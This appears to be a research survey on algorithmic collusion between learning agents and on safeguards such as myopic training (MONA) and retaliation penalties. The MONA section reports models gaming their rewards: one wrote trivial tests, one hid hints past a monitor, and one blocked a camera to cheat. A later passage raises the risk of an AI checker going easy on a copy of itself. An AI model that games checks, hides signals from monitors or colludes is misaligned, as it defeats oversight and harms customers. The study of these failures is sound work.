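An exploited learner isn't always worse off than it would be under ordinary competition. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers with no costs. Customers pay up to 1 and buy from the cheaper seller, so competition should push the price close to 0. One seller uses a no-regret learner to set its price. The other draws its price at random from a fixed distribution and never reacts to its rival.

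Suppose the second seller picks its price at random, uniformly between 0 and 1. If the learner charges x, it makes the sale with probability 1 − x and earns x(1 − x) on average, which is highest at x = 0.5. The learner therefore learns to charge 0.5 and earns an average of 0.25 a round, while the second seller earns 0.125 and customers pay 0.375. The researchers calculated numerically that with the best fixed distribution, each seller earns about 0.37 and the average price is about 0.74.

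The random seller can't threaten the learner, but it gives up immediate profit. When the learner charges 0.5, the random seller could charge 0.49, win every sale and earn almost four times as much, until the learner lowered its own price in response. The program has no patience or foresight, but whoever chose its fixed distribution needed both.

The arrangement is also stable if the first seller uses a no-swap-regret learner and the second uses the right fixed distribution, since neither can gain noticeably by switching to any other algorithm. However, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices in this market fall to the competitive level when both sellers use mean-based learners.

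### Which learner should an agent use?

A learner usually doesn't know what its opponent wants, so it can't choose the algorithm that works best against that opponent. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) defines an algorithm as Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm does at least as well against every possible opponent and clearly better against some. Every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal, but multiplicative weights is not in some games.

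This is a good argument for avoiding swap regret, but it doesn't identify one best algorithm, since infinitely many others meet the same standard. In some contract problems, both sides earn more when the learner can be manipulated.

### Do deployed agents learn this way?

The best evidence comes from online advertising. Braverman and colleagues cite a study by Nekipelov and colleagues in which most bidders on Bing behaved as no-regret learners would. But this doesn't show that a seller could exploit them as in the example, because many kinds of bidder have low regret, including some that are hard to manipulate.

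Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested GPT-4 and other language models on sequences of decisions and in repeated games. In most tests, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as it should for a no-regret learner. But GPT-4 failed in some simple cases, and the researchers leave open whether language models are no-regret learners. They also show that, under certain assumptions about the training data, a language model would behave like follow-the-perturbed-leader, an algorithm that adds random noise to each action's total past payoff and picks the action with the highest result. That algorithm is mean-based, so a model that behaved this way could be manipulated like the learner with three actions.

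Newer models that reason before acting may not fit this description. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents can learn to sustain cooperative equilibria if they infer their opponent's strategy and evaluate plans for later rounds. Agents that reason only about the current round generally can't sustain them. The proof depends on assumptions about how well the models update their beliefs and act on them, which may not hold in deployment.

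Language models can profit from simpler learners, but so far they seem to do so more by adapting quickly than by being patient. In Bichler and colleagues' harsher pricing market, standard algorithms that learn only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million periods to reach competitive prices. At one price every five minutes, that is about one to 95 years. Language-model agents adapted much faster and undercut these learners while their prices were still high. This advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that could work out what every possible price would have earned. A simple search rule that favoured recently profitable prices reproduced much of the behaviour, so undercutting a slow learner doesn't require a long-term plan.

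### Shaping how a partner learns

Reinforcement-learning agents usually have a similar weakness. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that researchers typically train them to improve their own policies without considering how their actions affect what others learn. Opponent-shaping methods try to exploit or correct this. LOLA (2018) includes a prediction of the opponent's next learning step in the agent's own update. M-FOS (2022) needs no such prediction because it trains the agent on rewards that span many of the opponent's updates.

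In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied this second approach to language models. Two copies of Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated its weights after every 20-round episode to raise its reward in that episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and was trained to maximise its total reward over all five, so it could benefit from changing how its partner learned.

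| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The figures are average points per round after training. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cooperated often enough to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually defected more. In the stag hunt, both players do best if both hunt the stag, but hunting a hare is safer. Two ordinary learners usually hunted hares, while the shaper led its partner to hunt the stag with it. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past moves did not produce these effects.

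The partner in the prisoner's dilemma was not a no-regret learner. Constant defection would have earned it at least 1 point a round whatever the shaper did, so its regret was at least 0.9 a round. It had probably stopped trying defection before the shaper began exploiting it. The result shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can leave an agent more exploitable than a no-regret algorithm would. All the agents were small and could answer with only one token per move.

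Exploitation can also be a step towards cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. These agents predict and choose moves from the record of play. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, and had to work out from the moves which kind of partner it faced.

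Weis and colleagues then examined the process in stages. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its partner's strategy and adapt to it within the episode. A second agent, trained against the first, learned extortion, making cooperation worthwhile for its partner while keeping the larger share of the gains. When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. In the full experiment, agents converged to mutual cooperation. They fell back to mutual defection if the researchers told them whom they were facing or removed the fixed strategies from training.

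### What would a more patient learner gain and risk?

In the leader-follower game, the follower lacks the foresight to hold out for a better deal. Suppose the leader plays D in 51% of rounds. The follower earns 0.51 a round from R and 0.49 from L, so it gives up only 0.02 a round by sticking with L. That leaves the leader with 0.49 a round instead of almost 2.5. If the leader gives in and plays D every time, it gets 2 a round and the follower gets 1. Even if the leader took 100 rounds to give in, holding out would be worthwhile for a follower with a δ of about 0.97 or more.

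Holding out is risky because the leader may be just as stubborn. Both players would then earn 0.49 a round, less than half of what they get in one-shot play. The leader might also be a simple program that never changes its mix, in which case holding out achieves nothing. A no-regret guarantee holds against every opponent, but a plan based on how an opponent will react can fail if that prediction is wrong.

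Foresight also makes an agent easier to threaten. In the prisoner's dilemma, a no-regret learner ends up defecting and averages at least about 1 point a round, because it ignores promises and threats about later rounds. The adaptive agents that Weis and colleagues trained responded to such promises and threats, which is why others could extort them. Responding to them also made mutual cooperation possible, and between two sellers it could sustain high prices at their customers' expense.

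## Can patient firms collude through short-sighted pricing software?

A firm that cares about years of profit can run pricing software that uses no information older than its rival's last price. The patience is then the firm's, as the principal, rather than the program's. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied an extreme case, a seller whose program set prices at random without reacting to anything.

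### Match or undercut

Suppose two firms sell the same product at either a high or a low price. Each earns 2 a day if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper firm earns 3 and the other earns 0. Before trading starts, each firm installs one of two programs, which then runs unchanged for ten days. "Match" charges the high price on the first day and then copies the rival's price from the day before. "Undercut" charges the low price every day. The table shows a firm's total earnings over the ten days.

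| | Rival installs Match | Rival installs Undercut |
|---|---|---|
| Firm installs Match | 20 | 9 |
| Firm installs Undercut | 12 | 10 |

Both firms installing Match is an equilibrium, because a firm that switched to Undercut would earn 12 instead of 20 over ten days. Against a rival running Match, a firm earns 2n over n days with Match and n + 2 with Undercut, so Match is at least as good if the programs run for two days or more.

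If the firm discounts each day by δ and the program runs for n days, matching is an equilibrium when δ + δ² + … + δⁿ⁻¹ ≥ 1. This means δ must be at least 0.62 if the program runs for three days, and just over 0.50 if it runs for ten. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a firm's daily δ is about 0.9999, so almost any real firm is patient enough, even though the program gives no weight to the future.

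Both firms installing Undercut is also an equilibrium, since a firm that switched to Match alone would earn 9 instead of 10. But if one firm chooses first and the other can read its program before choosing, the second does best by copying the first. The first firm therefore installs Match, and both earn 20. Low prices may no longer be an equilibrium if rivals can read a program before responding to it.

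### Programs that rivals can read

Salcedo's *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (2016) presents a general model in which each firm commits to a pricing program that can react to past prices. At random times, a firm gets a chance to replace its program after seeing its rival's. If customers arrive often and these chances are rare enough, then in every equilibrium joint profits almost certainly end up close to a monopolist's once each firm has had at least one chance to revise.

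A two-day example from Salcedo uses the same daily profits as above. Firm 1's program charges the low price on the first day and then copies Firm 2's previous price. Firm 2 can read this program. If Firm 2 charges the low price on both days, it earns 2 in total. If it charges the high price on the first day, it earns nothing that day, but Firm 1's program will charge the high price on the second day, and Firm 2 can then undercut it and earn 3. Firm 2 therefore prefers to charge the high price on the first day if the chance of Firm 1 replacing its program overnight is below 1/4. Firm 1 also earns 3 in total, more than the 2 it would earn from two days of low prices.

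Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, object that the revisions in this model are unrealistically rare. They calculate an effective discount factor, the weight on what happens after the next revision. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a factor of 0.5 would mean that firms revise their programs once every 20 years. With five revisions a year, the factor would be about 0.99.

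*Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) presents a model that allows frequent revisions. Each firm's program reacts to the rival's current price almost instantly, and the firms replace their programs at separate random times. With two prices, there are four possible programs: always price high, always price low, match the rival's price, or do the opposite of the rival.

Suppose firm A's program always charges the low price and firm B gets a chance to revise its own program. The price will stay low until A's next revision whether B installs "always low" or "match", so B loses no profit by matching. But if B matches, A can later switch to matching too and start at the high price, which both programs will then maintain. B therefore installs "match", and A does the same at its next revision.

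With the profits in this example, prices always end up high if each firm chooses based only on the program its rival is running now. With some other profits, the firms may instead take turns undercutting each other. When many prices are available, at least one firm eventually earns about as much as, or more than, it would if both charged the monopoly price.

If firms can also react to the history of earlier programs, the result depends on how often they revise their programs. In Lamba and Zhuk's calculations, only the high price survives at an effective discount factor of 0.4, but a wide range of outcomes is possible at 0.85. A low value here means that the current programs will probably run for most of the period the firm cares about, so the result doesn't contradict the usual rule that patience helps collusion. The firm must still be patient enough to value the profits it earns while those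 programs react to each other.

Since realistic discount factors are close to 1, the claim that collusion is inevitable depends on the assumption that firms ignore earlier programs. Lamba and Zhuk defend this assumption by showing that keeping prices low would require long, irregular sequences of programs, which they consider unrealistic.

### Faster programs

A firm can also soften competition by changing its prices more often than its rival. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) models firms that update their prices at different frequencies. For example, one firm might set its price every Sunday while the other updates every hour. The slower firm knows that its rival will respond to any price within the hour and keep that response for the rest of the week. It therefore has less reason to cut its price, because the rival would quickly cut its own.

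*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) gives a numerical example. If both firms set their prices simultaneously, each charges 1.00 and earns 0.75. If one can respond instantly, the slower firm charges 1.14 and earns 0.76, while the faster one charges 1.05 and earns 0.82. Prices are higher even if neither firm cares about next week's profit or threatens a price war. The slower firm only has to predict its rival's response.

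If the faster firm is also patient and commits to its program for a long time, prices can rise much further. Its program charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and otherwise sets the price that maximises the firm's immediate profit. The rival, which cares only about the current period, can do no better than charge 2.15 and earn 0.76, while the faster firm earns 1.21. A cartel that maximised joint profit would charge 2.00 for both products, and each firm would earn 1.00.

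By the same demand formula, the faster firm could raise its profit from 1.21 to about 1.43 for one period by cutting its price to 1.38. The firm must be patient to prefer a program that rules out this cut, because its rival would stop charging 2.15 if the rival expected it.

The rival doesn't have to know that the program exists. Brown and MacKay also consider a firm that adjusts its price by trial and error, seeing only its own prices and profits. Whenever it tries a lower price, the faster program cuts its price too, so the slower firm gains few customers. It learns to charge more than the competitive price, much as a patient leader can teach a no-regret learner to play the move the leader wants.

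### Choosing how a program learns

A firm may choose the settings of a learning program instead of choosing a fixed rule. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, by Ivan Conjeaud, studies two players who each set how often their Q-learner experiments. The Q-learners keep no record of past moves, but the players care about their average payoff over an endless game. In every equilibrium, both players earn strictly more than they would in one-shot competition.

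The proof relies on each player's option to use a program that never experiments. Suppose one player does this in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, while the other's program experiments by making a random move 10% of the time. Both programs learn to defect, but the experimenting program still cooperates by chance in 5% of rounds. The first player therefore averages 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2, while the other averages 0.95. If neither program experiments, both players also average more than 1. Since each player can guarantee itself more than the competitive payoff of 1, no equilibrium can give it less.

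In simulations, firms chose programs that experimented more than would have maximised the firms' joint payoff. A program that experiments more learns sooner that defecting is profitable, and can exploit a partner that is still cooperating. Competition between the firms therefore reduces collusion but doesn't eliminate it.

### What must a firm observe and revise?

The models require firms to know different things about their rivals and to keep their programs for different lengths of time.

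| Model | What a firm must know | When it can revise |
|---|---|---|
| Salcedo | The rival's full program | Rarely |
| Lamba and Zhuk | How the rival's program responds to each price | Much less often than the program changes its price |
| Brown and MacKay, speed only | That the faster firm will respond | As often as every pricing period |
| Brown and MacKay, speed and commitment | What the rival will accept | Rarely |
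| Conjeaud | The long-run payoff from each pair of settings | Never, after the first choice |

A firm usually can't read its rival's code. Lamba and Zhuk assume it can instead test every price and record the rival's responses, which costs little if the rival's program reacts within minutes. But this works only for simple programs. A program that plays grim trigger would treat the first low test price as cheating and never return to the high price.

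A commitment to match is also worth little if a firm can rewrite its program before the rival can respond. But a firm that never checks its program can lose out too. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon sellers of the same book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each cycle raised the price by about 27%, until it reached nearly $24 million.

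Firms can end up charging high prices without understanding each other's programs. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) describes a model in which firms make no commitments and treat the rival's price as outside their control, yet reach collusive prices.

### When people can delegate

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would use a program that can collude. Their 300 participants played five repeated pricing games, each with a 95% chance of continuing after every round. Customers bought from the cheaper of two firms if its price was at most 4. Prices of 0, 1 or 2 counted as competitive.

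The program was a Q-learner that the researchers had trained in advance and that no longer learned. It used win-stay-lose-shift, the strategy from the prisoner's dilemma experiments that punishes for one round. The cooperative price was 4 and the punishment price was 1. It is an equilibrium for all firms to use this strategy if δ is at least 0.67, well below the 0.95 chance of continuing.

One group of participants set their own prices. A second group could let a program set all their prices for a whole game, and a third could receive the program's recommendations and override them. Between 45% and 86% of participants in the last two groups adopted the program, depending on the game and the group. Adoption was higher when participants could override the program, but it fell in both groups as they gained experience.

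Prices were highest at first in the group that could delegate fully. By the last game, however, both groups with access to the program had significantly lower prices than the group without it. Participants had repeatedly overridden the program's recommendations or undercut rivals who used it, which discouraged others from adopting it. Many didn't leave the program in control, even though they had good reason to be patient and it could have carried out a patient strategy. Alternating between undercutting the program and accepting its punishment earns 180 and then 30, an average of 105 a round, compared with 120 for steady cooperation.

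### Evidence from real markets

Brown and MacKay tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early each Sunday morning. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more. The two fastest retailers responded to the weekly retailers' price changes within about two or three days.

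This pattern fits the model in which the slower firm charges more. Brown and MacKay fitted a version of the model to the data and estimated that average prices were 5% higher than they would be if all five retailers set prices simultaneously. That figure depends on the model being right. Differences in shipping costs don't seem to explain the price gaps, but differences in demand might.

Petrol stations provide evidence of a different mechanism. In German markets with two stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only if both stations adopted pricing software, according to Lamba and Zhuk. This looks more like two programs matching each other than one firm exploiting its speed, though it could also reflect ordinary collusion. In another market, a legal settlement stopped one petrol retailer from quickly observing and responding to its rivals' prices. According to Brown and MacKay,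 Byrne and colleagues found that the resulting difference in speed raised prices.

A patient firm may also be able to exploit other firms' price-matching software. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, alleging that it used a secret algorithm to find products whose prices rivals tended to match, raised those prices, and kept them high once the rivals followed. Amazon denies the allegations and the case is ongoing, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*.

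### AI providers with many clients

The patient principal could also be the company that supplies the advice. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models a few AI providers that each advise a large population of clients. The clients meet at random, play a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, and follow the advice they receive. Each provider tries to maximise its own clients' total payoff over many rounds, with later rounds discounted by δ, even though an individual client may play only once.

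Shared advice can produce cooperation even in a single round. Suppose one provider advises 90% of the players in a prisoner's dilemma and another advises 10%, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so it tells them all to cooperate. They average 2.7 points, more than any other advice would earn them. The small provider tells its clients to defect, and they average 4.6. Shaki and colleagues prove that in two-provider games of this kind, the larger provider's clients do worse on average than the smaller one's if its share is large enough.

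Patient providers can sustain many other outcomes over many rounds. Shaki and colleagues prove a folk theorem for providers that covers the same kind of payoffs as Fudenberg and Maskin's. The equilibrium is approximate, meaning a provider could gain very little by deviating.

The main difficulty is deciding whom to punish. Providers can see how often clients choose each move but not who advised them, so if too many defect, any provider could be responsible. In the proof, providers take turns being inspected. The inspected provider occasionally gives all its clients an unusual instruction at random times that only it knows.

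Suppose the inspected provider advises 30% of the players, and 40% of players suddenly depart from the plan. The inspected provider couldn't have caused this alone, so the others clear it and begin inspecting the next provider. A different provider that deviates often will eventually do so during one of these secret tests, and more players will then depart from the plan than the inspected provider advises. If the inspected provider deviates more often than the tests should require, the others punish it for a fixed number of rounds.

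This scheme requires every provider to know the others' shares of clients, observe what players do overall, and change its advice in response. The providers must also care about their clients' long-run total payoff, whereas developers typically train current models to help one user at a time. Shaki and colleagues present their model as a possible future, not a description of current systems. They also assume that clients can't switch providers, but a client advised to accept a loss for other clients' benefit would have good reason to leave.

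## Would training AI systems to be short-sighted prevent collusion, and at what cost?

A threat to retaliate tomorrow can't influence an agent that gives tomorrow's payoff no weight. One proposed safeguard against collusion is therefore to reward an AI agent for each round separately, so that later gains don't reinforce cooperation now. In a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator would earn the agent 5 points instead of 3, and the partner's next move wouldn't change the reward for that choice.

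To train short-sighted agents, engineers would have to treat each round as its own episode or set the training discount γ to 0 between rounds. Treating a whole 20-round match as one episode would not be enough, because agents could still earn more by cooperating for most of it. Engineers would also have to avoid choosing among trained agents by their long-run results, since that could select for patience even if training did not.

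A short horizon in training doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent, since a language model rewarded for one answer at a time can still write a ten-year plan.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Some designers want an agent that acts sensibly over the long run without being rewarded for long-run results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to do this, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, training maximises

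immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps never flow back to earlier ones, so the agent's foresight has to come from the overseer.

The experiments were about reward hacking rather than collusion. An agent hacks its reward when it earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivial tests. For example, when asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests, but its code did better on independent ones.

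In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model scored higher because it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor did not detect. With MONA, the score stayed at about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality made no difference.

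In the last experiment, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could block a camera and push in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original team's data that the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based their approval of each loan summary on the decision a frozen model made from it, the hints about nationality returned.

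The MONA paper also proves that a short-sighted agent acts optimally over the long run if the approval for each action equals the true long-run value of the situation it leads to, assuming the best possible play afterwards. An agent trained on such approval from a patient overseer would therefore learn to cooperate with a grim-trigger partner. Under MONA, the overseer plans for the long run instead of the agent, so whether the agent colludes depends on what the overseer approves.

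The team ran one test with two agents, which bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent valued the item more highly in half of the auctions. The researchers expected that agents would learn to take turns winning at a very low price under ordinary training, and that MONA, which trains agents on one auction at a time, would prevent this. Under ordinary training, the agents briefly tried signaling whether they valued the item highly, for example by opening at 0.0001 or 0.01, but they settled on competing, as they did under MONA. Since ordinary training produced no lasting collusion, the test can't show whether MONA would have prevented it.

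### When would a short horizon stop collusion?

The argument that short-sightedness would prevent collusion rests on the critical discount factor. An agent whose effective discount factor is below that value gains by defecting even against grim trigger, and milder threats would not keep it cooperating either.

How short-sighted the agent has to be depends on the payoffs. The critical discount factor is 0.5 with the usual payoffs, about 0.4 in the standard pricing simulation, and only 0.08 in one of the prisoner's dilemmas given to Q-learners. Engineers who don't know where an agent will be used would therefore have to aim for a discount factor close to zero.

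The best evidence that making agents short-sighted can prevent collusion comes from Keppo and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek agents priced competitively when prompted to use a discount factor of 0. But an operator could instead prompt a model to use 0.95, and training it on short episodes would not necessarily stop it from following that instruction.

A patient firm can therefore get around the safeguard if it is free to write the prompt or install a program that matches its rivals' prices. The safeguard can also fail if the agent has a goal that extends beyond the episode and training rarely forced the agent to choose between that goal and immediate reward.

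Pricing programs without patience can also arrive at collusive prices if they learn from misleading experience, as Q-learners with γ = 0 did. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) reports the same problem in simpler software that estimates demand and then sets the price that looks best. Even when the firms experimented independently, their prices became correlated and rose above the competitive level. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learners with random starting estimates have a positive chance of settling permanently on high prices, and that a pair of strategies with no punishment can sustain high prices.

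An agent may cooperate because it recognises its partner as a copy of itself and expects the copy to make the same choice. If it thinks the two choices will match with probability q, it expects 3q points from cooperating and 5 − 4q from defecting. It cooperates if q is above about 0.71, even in a single round with a discount factor of 0. Training on single rounds would discourage this reasoning, because defecting earns more against any given move, but the reasoning could survive if training included few such games.

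### What useful cooperation would be lost?

The calculation that makes collusion worthwhile also makes it worthwhile to keep an agreement, share the cost of repairs or leave enough fish in the sea. The table gives four invented examples. T is the payoff for cheating a cooperative partner, R is the payoff when both cooperate and P is the payoff when both cheat.

| Agreement | T | R | P | Lowest δ against grim trigger |
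|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shops keep their prices high | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Two neighbours share repairs to a road | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Two fishing fleets limit their catch | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Two factories lend each other spare parts | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |

The shops and the neighbours have identical payoffs, so no single discount factor can stop the shops from colluding and still let the neighbours cooperate. At δ = 0.4 neither pair cooperates, and at δ = 0.6 both can. The fishing fleets need a higher δ than the shops do, so any δ that lets the fleets cooperate also lets the shops collude. Only the factories could keep cooperating at a δ that stops the shops, and an engineer would have to know the payoffs in advance to choose that δ.

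The shops' agreement harms customers, whose losses don't appear in the players' payoffs. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) calls the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation the "boundary problem". A discount factor can't solve this problem because it contains no information about anyone outside the game.

Far-sighted approval could in principle preserve useful cooperation without encouraging collusion. Suppose an overseer gives the neighbours' agents 2.5 extra points for sharing repairs, but only if the other neighbour paid last time. Cooperating with a cooperator then scores 5.5, while defecting scores 5, so an agent trained with γ = 0 would learn tit-for-tat. The overseer could withhold this bonus from agents that keep prices high. But the overseer must be able to tell the two situations apart and must not want the profits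 of collusion, which rules out many firms that run pricing agents.

A short horizon also makes agents worse at long tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, warns that a naive version of short-sighted training might produce agents that can't plan for the long term. Ma and colleagues tested a much milder discount, a γ of 0.95 per turn, and even that made their larger models complete fewer tasks.

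Approval can make up for some of this loss, but only for plans that the overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move in a 2016 game of Go that experts at first thought was a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers advise against using MONA on current systems because they consider it unnecessary there, but recommend studying it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

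Building a good overseer is also hard. When Heath replaced perfect approval in the grid experiment with approval from a trained classifier, the best agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This was a small pilot with at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. The agent may have avoided cheating only because it had learned to do very little.

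Engineers could limit the damage from short-sighted training by counting only rewards from the current round. A negotiating agent could then plan through a whole negotiation, even one thousands of tokens long, without considering its effect on later ones. It would still do badly at work whose benefits span many rounds, such as building a reputation for fair dealing.

Training agents to be short-sighted does the least harm where they have no good reason to do each other favours. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that many proposals for overseeing AI rely on several AI systems, and raises the question of which proposals are most vulnerable to collusion. A model that checks another model's work, for example, loses nothing useful if it can't offer leniency now in exchange for leniency later. But if a company uses the same model for both jobs, the checker may be lenient because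 it recognises a copy of itself, and a short horizon would not prevent that.

### Can interventions leave patience alone?

Other remedies change how programs learn or whom they play against. The table lists results from Asker and colleagues, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Keppo and colleagues, and Sivachandran and Paleja. The outcome measures differ, so the rows can't be ranked.

| Intervention | Outcome | Without it | With it |
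|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners update their estimates for every price, not just the one they charged | Price of a product that costs 2 to make | 8.34 | 2.13 |
| Trained Q-learners get new partners | Price, from competitive (0%) to monopoly (100%) | 67% | 13% |
| A language model competes with a trained Q-learner instead of another language model | Price above the competitive level | 22% | 2% |
| Training penalises retaliation and adds invented experiences | Profit, from competitive (0%) to monopoly (100%) | 88% | 0.3% |

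The programs in the first row always had γ = 0, but they competed only when full updating also taught them what other prices would have earned. Full updating worked less well for programs with a memory and a positive γ, so a short horizon and full updating seem to work best together.

If the programs keep learning, giving them new partners disrupts collusion only temporarily. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the re-paired programs in the 2020 pricing study needed tens of thousands of periods to coordinate again. At one price every five minutes, 20,000 periods last about ten weeks. Rotating partners during training could backfire. When Kasberger and colleagues trained prisoner's dilemma programs this way, the programs learned grim trigger, a punishment that also works on partners they haven't trained with.

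Keppo and colleagues found that mixing different types of algorithm reduced collusion. The effect was smaller when the Q-learner kept learning, with prices 8% above the competitive level. Pairing a large language model with a smaller version didn't help. Prices were still 21% above the competitive level because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

### Penalising retaliation

Sivachandran and Paleja try to remove the punishment directly and leave the training discount at 0.95. Their method, CURB, compares a program's pricing after its rival has charged a relatively low price with its pricing in other periods. Suppose the program charges 1.80 in 20% of periods after a low rival price and in 90% of other periods, and charges 1.50 the rest of the time. The two patterns differ by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and training subtracts a multiple of this difference from the program's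 reward. One version uses a multiple of 0.2, which makes the penalty 14% of a firm's monopoly profit, or about two-fifths of what the firm gains from full collusion.

The penalty alone only partly reduced collusion. Programs can avoid it by charging the monopoly price whatever their rival does, and they may never discover that undercutting would then be profitable. CURB therefore adds five invented experiences every 100 periods, in which a program undercuts its rival and the rival does not respond. These experiences had almost no effect alone, but combined with the penalty they brought profits almost exactly to the competitive level. With three firms, achieving this required a stronger penalty.

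The proof behind the method covers two players and requires the penalty multiple to exceed the gap between the best and worst payoffs. The market's demand formula puts that gap at about 1 on the scale used. The method worked in these simulations with multiples of 0.2 and 0.5, so the theorem doesn't explain its success. The penalty also can't detect high prices that involve no retaliation, such as those in *Learning to Charge More*.

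Applied everywhere, CURB would destroy useful reciprocity as thoroughly as a short horizon would. Tit-for-tat always responds differently to cooperation and defection, so it would receive the largest possible penalty. CURB's advantage is that designers can choose what counts as defection and penalize only coordination that harms third parties. They still have to decide which coordination is harmful, and a firm that profits from collusion has little reason to adopt the penalty voluntarily.

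A regulator could instead audit agents from outside. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes detailed logs, audits that replay an agent's decisions, and rewards for agents that report collusion. Sanctions are harder to apply to agents than to people, because an operator can easily copy or modify a sanctioned agent.

### Contracts for agents that ignore the future

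Enforceable contracts could preserve useful cooperation between agents that ignore the future. If defecting brings an immediate fine of more than 2 points, cooperating is the best choice in a single round of the usual prisoner's dilemma, whatever the discount factor. Unlike a discount factor, courts can also distinguish useful cooperation from collusion, by enforcing an agreement to share repairs and refusing to enforce one to fix prices.

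An agent trained with γ = 0 has no reason to sign a contract whose benefits arrive in the next step, so its principal would have to sign for it or reward it for signing. Contracts also work only for conduct that a third party can verify. The neighbours could prove who paid for the road, but two fishing fleets might find it much harder to prove how much each had caught.
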